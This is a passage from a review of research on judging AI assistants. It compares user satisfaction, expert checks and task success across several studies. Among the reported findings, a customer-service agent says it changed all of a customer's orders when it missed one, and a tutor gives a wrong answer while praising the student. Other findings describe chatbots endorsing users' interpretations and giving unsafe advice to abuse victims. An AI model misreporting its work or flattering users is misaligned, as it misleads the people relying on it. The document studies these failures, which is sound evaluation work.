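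One of the researchers then read every judgement and sorted the complaints into 20 categories. A colleague checked 60 of them and agreed with 90%. The table gives the nine most common faults and each one's share of the complaints about that kind of output.

| Output | Fault | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies to all the user's work something true of only some papers | 17.9% |
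| Profile | Presents a habit of the whole field as the user's own | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y", when the user is Y) | 12.2% |
| Action | Is so narrow that the report would leave too much out | 43.8% |
| Action | Strays from what the user wanted to find out | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Uses a style or format the user didn't want | 25.3% |
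| Report | Ignores part of what the action required | 22.8% |

The LLM judge's instructions help explain how it could miss such faults. The profile statement "You enumerate contributions" is true of almost anyone who publishes in computer science, so it is useless for personalising a report. But a statement failed the accuracy test only if it contradicted the papers it cited.

The judge's instructions for actions give the example of someone who asks for the best question-answering datasets. A proposal to draw connections to summarisation benchmarks does not count as a conflict, because the system could do that and still answer the question. But a researcher who has to pick a dataset by Friday may well find those connections distracting.

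Under the instructions, a report meets a request for a section on metrics if it has one, so a page of generalities under the right heading would pass. The researcher reading that page would make the most common type of complaint about reports.

Balepur and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that their offline metrics miss all nine faults. At least three of the faults overlap with something they had tried to measure. They scored how specific each profile statement was, which should fall when a profile is full of habits common to the field, and the system averaged only 3.73 out of 5. They also tested for actions that conflict with the question and for reports that fail to carry out an action.

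The remaining 27% is also not an unmet-need rate, because the offline scores come from synthetic users, while the complaints come from real users and concern different profiles, actions and reports. Nobody ran the metrics on the 1,044 items that people judged, so we don't know how many of the disliked items would have passed. Finding out would have taken little extra work.

The complaints still show what bothers people. Only 10.1% of those about reports concerned false statements, invented statements or wrong citations, the errors an answer key is designed to catch. Far more concerned vagueness or format. This may be partly because participants had only about 15 minutes for rating and could have missed errors. Some complaints could only have come from the participants themselves. For example, they rejected accurate profile statements about work they didn't care about, and turned down actions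 because they doubted the system could carry them out.

The 1,044 judgements came from only 21 people. A demanding participant will be demanding about everything, so the 73% could change considerably with a different 21. All were computer scientists who used one product for one session. They also rated the reports before doing anything with them, so the participant who called the system potentially "a great timesaver" was making a prediction.

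Unspoken needs are a harder problem. One student in the trial said of a profile, "It captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed". So a system can bring out a need the user had not put into words, if it happens to propose the right thing. If the user doesn't think of a need and the system doesn't propose it, no item on the screen represents it and nobody rates it. For example, the lift at Eastmere could go unmentioned for all 90 minutes.

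### Whether a judge could have predicted the complaints

Interviews are slow and expensive, so Balepur and colleagues also tested whether LLM judges could have found the same faults when told what to look for. For each common fault, they matched every item that a user had disliked for that reason with two items the same user had liked, one picked at random and one chosen for its similar style. Four judges received a definition of the fault, six worked examples and the context the user had seen, then predicted whether the user was satisfied.

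Participants liked about 67% of the items, so always guessing "satisfied" would be right that often. None of the four judges did significantly better than that on any fault. Giving them fewer examples or leaving out the definitions didn't help.

This is a poor result for the judges, but it doesn't prove that they knew nothing about what users wanted. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the disliked items and 30% of the liked ones. Its flags carry real information, since a disliked item is twice as likely to get one. Its accuracy over one disliked and two liked items is

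(0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.67

which is the same as for someone who never flags anything. A developer could still use such a judge to decide which outputs to show to people first. The tests were also small. The researchers required only 50 examples for a fault, and at that size a judge would need an accuracy of roughly 80% or more to beat the baseline convincingly.

The test rules out replacing the user's verdict with that of a strong general-purpose model given a sensible prompt, a substitute many researchers would choose. Balepur and colleagues allow that a model trained on many real verdicts might do better. Model judges have a better record on some other tasks, but researchers in this field seldom check them against users. Of 31 papers on personalisation from a leading language-processing conference in 2025, Balepur and colleagues found only two that had run a study with real users.

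### Programmers rating work on their own projects

Interviews with 21 people can find faults, but ranking models takes many more users. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, ran their study inside OpenHands, an open-source software agent that edits and runs code by itself in response to instructions. Over 15,000 people used it for their own programming work, in more than 36,000 sessions. The researchers varied the language model behind the agent, among other things. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, a prompt in the chat window let the user rate it from one to five stars.

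Only about 5% of sessions got a rating, which left 1,747 sessions with an average of 4.07 stars. To make use of the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had saved its changes to a shared repository. They then estimated satisfaction with each version of the agent as

average actual rating + λ × (average predicted rating of unrated sessions − average predicted rating of rated sessions)

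The factor λ controls how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the actual ratings average 4.0, and the model predicts an average of 4.1 for the rated sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. With λ at 1, the estimate is 4.0 + (3.9 − 4.1) = 3.8. If the model predicts ratings that are too high by the same amount in every session, the error cancels out in the subtraction. The table shows the results with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

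| Change to the agent | Actual ratings only | With predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Plan hidden to plan shown | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |

Users were happier with Claude 4 Sonnet than with its predecessor or GPT-5. Chen and colleagues matched seven types of programming task to seven benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude 4 Sonnet on six of the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude 4 Sonnet on four of the seven types of task.

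The disagreement comes from three types of task where GPT-5 had the higher benchmark score but the lower user rating: repairing code from a vague description, doing research on the web, and writing a program from scratch. The gap was largest for writing from scratch, where GPT-5's benchmark score was 19% higher and its rating 18% lower. On the other four types, the model with the higher benchmark score also had the higher rating. Chen and colleagues also report a weak negative correlation between the differences in benchmark score and the differences in rating, but with only seven pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be statistically significant.

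Even the three disagreements are uncertain. The percentages in the paper's comparison of the two models imply that it included 133 sessions with GPT-5, or about 19 for each type of task, so a gap on any single type could be due to chance. The overall preference for Claude 4 Sonnet is better supported, since it appears whether or not the predicted ratings are included.

The fault counts seem to contradict the users' ratings. A smaller language model labelled the faults in each session and found fewer with GPT-5. It labelled the agent as misunderstanding the user in 18% of sessions, against 28% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and as leaving work incomplete in 35%, against 46%. Chen and colleagues think this may be because users gave up early, rather than because they disliked a better agent for its manner or speed. The labelling model relied on evidence in the users' messages, and people sent GPT-5 about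 30% fewer of them (13.5 per session, down from 19.2). Someone who gives up after two attempts leaves few complaints to label. The share of sessions in which code reached the shared repository also fell, from 61% to 45%, which fits with people giving up.

The field study has the large sample and real needs that a laboratory lacks, but 95% of its sessions have no rating. The correction with λ assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, but people who gave ratings had sent noticeably more messages. If the most annoyed users leave without rating, no formula can recover their opinions from other users' ratings. The researchers also did not check whether the code worked. A programmer may give five stars to a program that fails a week later, and Chen and colleagues suggest that future evaluations also measure whether the problem got fixed.

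### Satisfaction with chat platforms

Surveys are further removed from individual answers. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked users of seven chat platforms in late 2025 how satisfied they were with each one they had used in the past six months. They compared the platforms using the 237 responses, out of 388, that came from one version of the questionnaire.

| Platform | People rating it | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
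|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 |

The top three are statistically indistinguishable. Awan and colleagues suggest that once models pass a certain level of ability, users care more about the interface, style, price and content rules than about further gains on benchmarks. If they are right, the gap between benchmark scores and user relevance would be wide among the leading models. But the survey is not strong enough evidence for this, and the simplest reason is that its groups are small. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true difference between Claude and ChatGPT could be about a third of a point in either direction, which is more than the observed gap between ChatGPT and Gemini.

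The researchers raise the possibility of a ceiling effect. If most people are fairly content with the product they use, their ratings will cluster around 4 whatever they think of the finer differences. However, Llama did get lower ratings on the same scale, and only 27% of ChatGPT's users chose the top score, so most could have rated it higher. A five-point scale may be too coarse to separate three good products.

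People also rate assistants more leniently with a number than in their own words. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked paid online workers to chat with one of six models about whatever they liked, without telling them which one. An automated interviewer then asked about the experience. In the 1,206 sessions that passed a quality filter, the workers' explicit ratings averaged 4.58 out of 5. A language model also scored their interview answers from 1 to 3, and the averages were 2.60 for understanding the request and 2.29 for meeting the need. On a scale from 0 to 100, the explicit rating is about 90 and the score for meeting the need is about 65.

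The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest explicit rating of the six models but one of the best scores for general impressions in the interviews, while Llama had the highest explicit rating and a poor score for general impressions. Some of the leniency is probably because workers who depend on the approval of the people who pay them have a reason to be polite. Many also had no pressing need, because the job was to chat for 10 to 15 minutes. Still, Awan and colleagues mainly asked how satisfied the workers were, which is different from asking whether the assistant gave them what they needed.

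Self-selection could also produce the tie. People who dislike a platform stop using it and drop out of its average. More than half of the ChatGPT users in the survey had used it for over 18 months, which was plenty of time to leave if they disliked it. Most of the DeepSeek users had started within the previous six months and may still have been enjoying the novelty.

The effect of who is in the group can be large. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, and people who came to it from elsewhere gave it 2.82. These newcomers were 28% of its users. Among Claude's users, 71% had started with another tool. If ChatGPT had the same mix and nothing else changed, its average would be

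0.29 × 4.16 + 0.71 × 2.82 = 3.2

or more than half a point lower. Awan and colleagues think that people get attached to the tool that set their expectations. It may also be that someone who tried ChatGPT second already had a favourite. Either way, the mix of users moves the score far more than the 0.02 points between the top three.

It is also unclear what people were rating, because a platform combines a model with an app, a price, usage limits and rules about what it will discuss. ChatGPT's users rated its interface as their strongest reason for choosing it (4.06 out of 5), well above the quality of its answers (3.55). DeepSeek's users chose it mainly because someone recommended it. Respondents' main frustration was invented facts, but they also complained about message limits and slow replies.

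Llama's two results fit this explanation well. In the survey, where people reached Llama mostly through third-party apps, it came last. In the study by Liu and colleagues, where every model appeared unnamed in the same chat window, Llama got the highest explicit rating. This is only suggestive, because the samples and probably the model versions differed, but it seems unlikely that the model alone explains both results.

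The survey's ratings for particular kinds of work reflect users' needs more closely than its overall satisfaction ratings do, and they vary more between platforms. For technical tasks, Claude got 4.00, DeepSeek 3.80, ChatGPT 3.65 and Gemini 3.19, while ChatGPT led for learning and research. Platforms that tie in overall satisfaction can therefore be good at different things. Even these ratings summarize months of use from memory, and nobody can trace them to a single question and answer.

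### Votes on answers to one's own prompt

In public arenas, people again judge single answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two answers to their own prompt. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they can continue the conversation before voting, and can also declare a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so brand loyalty, a favourite app and the price of a subscription can't affect it. An arena therefore avoids much of what makes the survey hard to interpret.

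*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations with models that search the web, along with 12,652 votes, in seven weeks from users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a fact that someone could look up. The rest were requests for things like recommendations, analysis or guidance, for which an answer key would be hard to write. The researchers defend using the asker's vote because "only the original user knows the hidden intent behind their prompt", which is close to what theorists mean by user relevance.

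To check that people weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the other 32%, the user may have known something about the need that the experts didn't, or may have voted carelessly. A researcher could tell these apart by asking the same person to vote again later, since careless votes should change more often than votes based on a hidden need. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, had its hired annotators vote again after at least two weeks and reported that their votes were reliable. Members of the public who vote once and leave are harder to recheck.

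Miroyan and colleagues also looked at which features of an answer go with winning. Arenas usually turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the two scores. Miroyan and colleagues added terms for the differences between the two answers, such as how long each was and how many sources it cited. Longer answers tended to win. So did answers with more citations, and it made little difference whether the cited page supported the claim next to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On the study's standardised scale, a one-unit lead in either raises the odds of winning by about a third.

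This is only a correlation, from about 800 conversations, but it suggests that many voters count links without opening them. When someone votes for an answer because of a link that doesn't support it, the vote is good evidence of user relevance but poor evidence of usefulness, as was Martin's approval of the breathing exercises.

Other results suggest that voters do pay attention to what they need. The effect of length was less than half as large when the prompt asked for a simple fact. Citing Wikipedia slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found cases where the article was too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events. An assessor who checked only that the source was reputable and on topic would have accepted those answers.

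Arenas do not check whether responses are true. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 items from people's conversations with AI and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. People can catch errors in subjects they know, but they often ask about unfamiliar ones.

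Compar:IA is an arena backed by the French government. Its leaderboard reflects relative preferences, which depend on who visits and what they ask, and its operators don't present it as a formal benchmark (*compar:IA*, 2026). *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 of the arena's votes, warns that people may respond to presentation as well as substance.

Because the votes are relative, they are seriously limited as a measure of unmet needs. If both answers give Ruth the 23:10 train and one has a neater layout, she votes for the neater one, and the winning model's score goes up. Only the "both are bad" button directly records a failure, and Ruth would have no reason to press it unless she knew about the lift.

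Seeing two answers can help with that, though. If one response is 23:10 and the other is a question about whether she needs step-free access, Ruth learns from the comparison that her question was incomplete. She will probably vote for the second response. That would be a good vote, but it relies on something she would not have learned from a single assistant that answered 23:10.

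## When the user is satisfied but the task has failed

A vote or a star rating records what a user thought of an answer at the time of rating. Ruth would approve of "23:10" on Saturday and miss her train on Sunday. Researchers worried before the web that satisfaction and success could differ. Ankeny (1991), in *Evaluating End-User Services*, compared the two among 600 untrained users of online search services. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) named both mismatches in their title, *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*. Ruth's approval on Saturday is satisfaction with failure. In an unsatisfied success, the task succeeds but the user is unhappy.

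### Customer-service conversations that felt fine

Customer-service agents can change a customer's orders as well as talk, yet developers often choose between two versions of an agent without involving any customers. A simulated user plays the customer, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the version with the higher average goes live. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested whether this procedure favours agents that complete the task. Most of their conversations came from a benchmark in which a simulated customer contacts a shop or an airline, and a program then checks whether the company's records are correct. Task success on this benchmark therefore hardly depends on anyone's opinion.

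In one conversation, a customer asked an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, v-neck, size small. The agent said it had made the changes, and the customer ended the chat, but the agent had missed an order. Three people who read the conversation gave it an average of 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction.

The same three people rated 150 transcripts, seeing only what the customer would have seen. In the table, an average rating of 5 or more counts as satisfied.

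| Panel's rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All transcripts | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The failure rate was 57.5% among the transcripts the panel found satisfactory and 57.3% among all transcripts (bottom row), so knowing that the panel liked a conversation would not have helped a developer predict whether it had failed. If 90% of all the transcripts had failed, the same 57.5% would have made the panel's approval a helpful sign. The 57.3% isn't an estimate of how often such agents fail in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of transcripts.

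With only 40 satisfactory transcripts, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. The correlation between the panel's ratings and success is better evidence because it uses all 150 transcripts. It was −0.147, with a rough 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.01, so it is very unlikely that the ratings rose with success.

This is partly because the panel's raters were instructed to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and were warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Raters who follow that instruction will not look for a missed order. Their scores for how helpful the agent seemed did no better, but those scores were closely correlated with the satisfaction scores and probably reflect the same general impression.

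The panel did notice failures that were visible in the replies. The researchers had deliberately impaired some versions of one agent in the sample. Three had a tight limit on message length, so their replies could break off midway, and the panel gave them averages between 2.7 and 3.1. A fourth wrote complete messages but had to stop after six steps, so it completed none of its tasks. The panel couldn't see that the database entries were empty and gave it 4.6, above the average of about 4.2 for the versions that worked.

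If the panel gave low ratings to most of the crippled versions, the slightly negative overall correlation implies that among the working versions, failures were rated higher than successes. Some of the successes may have been correct refusals. When a customer demands a refund that company policy forbids, a polite "no" can count as a success even though the customer doesn't get the refund.

### A judge that could see whether the task was done

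Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models judge about 3,700 conversations by 25 agents in two roles. One was a supervisor who saw the customer's goal and every action the agent took, and who scored policy and task resolution first. The other was an ordinary shopper who saw only the conversation and rated how it felt. The table gives the results for the main supervisor, Claude Opus 4.8, and for the shopper. The shopper's correlation was calculated from the published averages for each agent.

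| | Supervisor | Shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate among conversations it approved (40.2% of all conversations failed) | 20.0% | 32.7% |
| Correlation between its ranking of the agents and their ranking by task success | 0.94 | About 0.84 |
| Chose the worse of two agents whose success rates were at least 10 points apart | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Chose the worse of two agents less than 10 points apart | 31% | 30% |

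Failure was half as likely when the supervisor approved. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor's access to evidence, but the two roles also had different instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of access and instructions. The supervisor could also be wrong despite having access, and gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

The shopper surprisingly put most of the agents in roughly the right order, given how little its approval meant for a single conversation. This is probably because more capable models are usually both more pleasant and more successful, and the difference shows in averages over a hundred or more conversations. Labels in a test collection can also rank systems well while being wrong about many documents. But averages can mislead badly. The shopper gave one version of Qwen3-32B and one of GPT-5.4 average scores of 5.60 and 5.56, although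 the first completed 37% of its tasks and the second 77%.

When two agents were nearly equal, the judge chose the worse one in 27 of 87 pairs, while a coin toss would have been wrong in about half. The estimated range for the judge's true error rate was 12% to 50%, so it may have done no better than chance. Some of the 27 may not be the judge's errors. Each agent's measured success rate had a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so an agent that scored a few points higher was not necessarily better. Either way, a developer could not rely on the judge to choose between such agents. These close pairs are common when all the candidates are good, and they made up 55% of the pairs among the stronger half of the agents.

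### People rating their own conversations

These tests had no real users, only simulated customers and a panel of outsiders with no stake in the result. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) suggests that the lack of real users matters. Live users of an assistant for recipes and DIY rated their own conversations, and outside annotators rated conversations from the same system. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own. Users who completed their task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17 out of 5. This could be because success pleased them, or because people who disliked the assistant gave up early.

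Data on mathematics tutoring offer more direct evidence, because the people who had the conversations also rated them. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to choose a competition-style problem that interested them and work through it with one of nine AI tutors. The workers then rated the tutor from 1 to 10 and submitted an answer. Bodhwani and colleagues analysed 50 of these conversations. Workers rated the tutor 8 or higher in 31 of them, and 12 of those 31 (38.7%) ended in a wrong answer.

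One of the 12 concerned 11 players who each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 in total, then announced that the answer was 165 and congratulated the student. The student gave it 10 out of 10.

Bodhwani and colleagues found that the 38.7% was significantly higher than 20%, the highest rate they would accept from a sound measure. As with the panel, though, it is more useful to compare it with the failure rate among all conversations. In the 427 conversations of more than one turn that Dou and colleagues analysed, about 34% of the answers were wrong. If the 50 were typical, highly rated conversations failed about as often as any others. But the sample is too small to show whether the tutors' good ratings are worthless or a modest sign of success, because 12 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate anywhere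 from about 24% to 56%.

The averages for the nine tutors are also inconclusive. GPT-4o had the highest rating (8.41) and one of the highest shares of correct answers (78%). Phi-3 medium, a small model from Microsoft, had a slightly higher share (79%) but the second-lowest rating (5.67). It also tended to give away the solution. Dou and colleagues excluded conversations where it did this in its first reply, but its remaining conversations were still the shortest of the nine tutors'. A student who wants to learn has good reason to dislike a tutor that gives away the answer, so the low rating may be a better guide than the correct answer to whether the tutor met the student's need.

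### Plans people prefer and plans that help

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test by having people predict what would help them and then do the task. The 126 participants answered multi-step mathematics and trivia questions. Language models had written two plans for each of 300 questions, and a participant first chose the one that looked more helpful. The website then assigned one of the two at random, regardless of that choice, and revealed it one step at a time. Participants had three minutes and either a calculator or a search engine.

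To decide which plan was more helpful, the researchers had to allow for the fact that a skilled person may succeed with a bad plan. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form, it sets the chance of a correct answer at

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and γ controls how sharply skill matters. With γ = 1, someone whose skill is 1 has a 73% chance when β is 0 and a 50% chance when it is 1. The researchers added a similar equation for speed. Since both plans are for the same question, the plan with the lower β is the more helpful one.

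The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These figures probably understate people's judgement a little, because each plan had only about seven users, so the plan measured as more helpful must sometimes have been the less helpful one. Plans were assigned at random, and people who received the plan they had chosen were about as accurate and as fast as people who received the plan they had rejected.

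Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked for the average number of three-pointers a basketball player made per game, given that the player scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each. Most participants preferred the plan that used season totals and divided at the end. The other plan divided first, giving 23 points a game, then subtracted 14 and divided the remaining 9 by 3. Both methods are correct, but only 30% of the people following the first plan got the right answer on their first attempt, while everyone following the second did.

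Another question was where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, came from. The preferred plan used a single search, which sent one participant to an irrelevant page. The rejected plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it succeeded. Nobody could have known how the search engine would respond just by reading the plans. In a separate sample of failures, most happened because people carried out a correct step badly, so checking the plans for errors wouldn't have predicted those either.

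For the mathematics questions, people favoured plans with fewer steps, although these turned out to be no more helpful. Citations may influence votes in a similar way. In Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations to pages that contradicted the claim should have reduced an answer's votes if voters were opening the links, but they had no significant effect.

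The plan experiment is the best evidence here that approval before use can fail to predict success, because the same group of people judged the plans and used them, and participants were randomly assigned which plan to use. However, the tasks were quiz questions whose answers participants could not have judged in advance. Someone choosing between two plans for moving house already knows a good deal about the house, the van and how much they can lift, and might choose better.

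### Advice with faults that readers did not mark down

Some answers are never tested as clearly as the answer to a quiz question. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people in distress. Suppose someone writes that a colleague left them off an email to humiliate them. An assistant can soothe them ("That must have hurt"), reframe the event (perhaps the colleague forgot) or endorse their interpretation (yes, the colleague meant to humiliate you). Endorsing it can feel supportive while making the person more certain of an interpretation that may be wrong.

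The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts three ways: in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist. The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Then 94 adults each read one post and its three replies. They rated the friend at 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness, the therapist at 2.78 and the default at 2.73, but the differences were not significant.

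When the researchers asked directly about endorsement, a majority of the raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances (60%) on which two clinically trained annotators agreed. This comparison is less reliable because the trained annotators often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on endorsement was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The raters were also reading about someone else's problem. Someone writing in distress might be less likely to heed a warning about a flattering reply, but would at least know what the colleague had done before.

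The equal helpfulness ratings also may not have been mistaken. Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to people after they read a reply, and they point out that endorsement is sometimes right, such as when a person really has been treated unfairly. The study shows that developers can't tell from helpfulness ratings whether an assistant endorses people's interpretations. Developers who care about that have to measure it separately.

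The faults are easier to establish in the next case. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) collected questions about partners who use spyware, trackers or shared accounts to control someone, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots made for victims of domestic abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Experts checked the replies for accuracy, completeness and safety against guidance from specialist organisations, and found at least one fault in 86% of them. Several replies recommended a VPN to deal with spyware already on the phone, but a VPN hides a person's internet address and doesn't remove spyware. Many didn't warn that cutting off an abuser's access could provoke violence.

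The researchers then asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate how confident they would be in following the advice in the replies and how difficult it would be to follow. Most were at least somewhat confident. Their ratings did not differ significantly between replies the experts had called perfect and the rest. Aimee's replies had the highest average confidence rating and the lowest average difficulty rating, yet the experts judged 74% of them unsafe, the largest share among the four.

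Only 22 of the rated replies were perfect, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The experts and the survivors were also answering different questions. A reply can be both easy to follow and dangerous, so calling it easy doesn't contradict the experts. But for a frightened person deciding what to do tonight, confidence in the advice probably leads to action, and these ratings don't show that confidence was higher when the advice was sound.

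### When the expert misreads the need

The abuse study also gives good reasons not to replace askers with assessors. Prakash and colleagues left the experts out of the ratings for confidence and difficulty because they believed that only people with experience of abuse could judge whether advice was workable. When one reply suggested a separate phone plan, a participant wrote that this would be hard "when my spouse is paying the bills" and could start an argument about why she wanted it. Participants raised the fear of provoking a partner 72 times and complained just as often that replies were overwhelming, including one of 692 words. An expert who scores such a reply for completeness may want it to be even longer.

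The experts knew the general danger of provoking an abuser, but they could not know who paid a particular person's phone bill. The survivors in this study supplied such facts about their own lives but missed technical faults, as Hjørland's argument about mistaken users would predict. Even for the survivors, the needs behind the questions were someone else's, because the questions came from published interviews and online forums.

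A check on task success can also miss the user's need, because it depends on how someone defined success, as the customer-service benchmark's designers did. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users, includes a tutoring case in which a program passed its tests and the worked example gave the right number, but the assistant wrongly explained the step the user wanted to understand. A check against an answer key would count this as a success. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a similar test of agents that operate a computer, simulated users were unhappy with some completed tasks, and some failed tasks looked finished. Simulated users can't show how common such mismatches are among people, but the tutoring case shows that an answer can be right without helping the student understand.

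Automated quality scores don't avoid the problem. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) reports that scores for the AI summaries above search results generally correlated only weakly with the satisfaction users reported. This matters because a searcher may be dissatisfied with a good summary that answers a different question from the one they had in mind, and a score based only on the query and the summary cannot detect that.

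Experts do make mistakes, and this limits what they should be asked to judge, but user approval still doesn't measure whether the advice works. The survivor who rejects a new phone plan because of the bills is right about the bills, but that isn't evidence of whether a VPN stops spyware.

### What an asker can judge, and when

How much to trust a user's approval depends on whether the user already has the facts that would show a fault in the answer and, if not, whether they will learn those facts from the outcome.

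| When the asker can judge | What they can judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On reading the answer | Whether it is clear, tells them something new, addresses what they meant and fits circumstances they know about | A new phone plan, when a partner pays the bills |
| After acting on it | Whether it worked, if failure is plain to see | A missed T-shirt order, or a train that Ruth can't board |
| Only with outside checking | Whether it is correct, if the outcome shows nothing or could have other causes | Martin's ulcer, or a wrong sum that the tutor praised |

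Whether a user can spot an error depends on the person as well as the question. A mathematician would have seen that the 165 was wrong on reading it. Outside checking doesn't always require an expert, either. Anyone can usually tell whether a linked page supports a claim, but only if they open it.

People also change their minds over time about what they approved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users in conversations that risked distorting what they believed, valued or did. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was lower where there were signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, which the paper attributes to the regret those signs often included. Users who gave a rating before they felt regret might have approved.

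Waiting for the outcome is only acceptable when failure does little harm. A customer can return a T-shirt, but someone who follows advice to change a password and whose partner then becomes violent can't undo it. In such cases an expert has to check the answer before anyone uses it, even though the asker could eventually judge it.

A single answer may need all three kinds of judgement. Suppose an assistant tells someone to remove spyware by backing up their phone and resetting it. The user knows at once whether they can do this without their partner noticing, and finds out later whether their photos came back. But they may not be able to tell whether the spyware is gone, because it can survive a reset if someone has removed the phone's built-in protections, and the phone may still seem normal.

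## Language models in place of assessors and users

Most of the studies so far needed people to read answers, rate them or act on them, which is slow and expensive. A large language model can label thousands of documents overnight or simulate the user in a thousand conversations, and researchers now use models for both jobs. A model that replaces an assessor only has to predict a judgement, but one that replaces a user also has to leave out facts, misread replies and give up at about the points where a person would.

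### Choosing a model by its agreement with searchers

Microsoft's Bing search engine has used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline evaluation since late 2022. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company picked its labelling model. It first collected labels from people who had done the searches themselves, including employees and contractors doing their normal work and members of the public who sent in feedback. They marked at least two results per query as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time they needed the information and with the whole results page in view. The researchers then tried different prompts on pairs of results and kept the prompt whose labels most often ranked the searcher's preferred result higher. By the time of the paper, they had about 2.5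 million such pairs from around fifty countries.

Researchers usually test an LLM judge against assessors, so every disagreement counts as the model's error, even when the assessor misread the need. Testing against labels from the searchers themselves allows a model to score higher than the assessors, as GPT-4 did at Bing. Compared with typical crowd workers, the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate, Microsoft's own staff 24% and GPT-4 28%. GPT-4 also cost a twentieth as much as typical crowd workers. The published results give accuracy only relative to those workers, so they don't show how often GPT-4 still contradicted the searcher. Even so, retraining part of the search engine on GPT-4's labels produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

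The method measures user relevance at the time of the search. If Ruth had marked the timetable "good" on Saturday, Bing's procedure would have favoured a model that also labelled it "good". Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that distracting captions or unreliable pages can sway searchers. Their collection also describes what each searcher wanted, and they expect labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which lack such descriptions.

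They ran a second experiment on public data, with 3,000 labelled documents from an older TREC collection, and measured agreement with TREC's assessors by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

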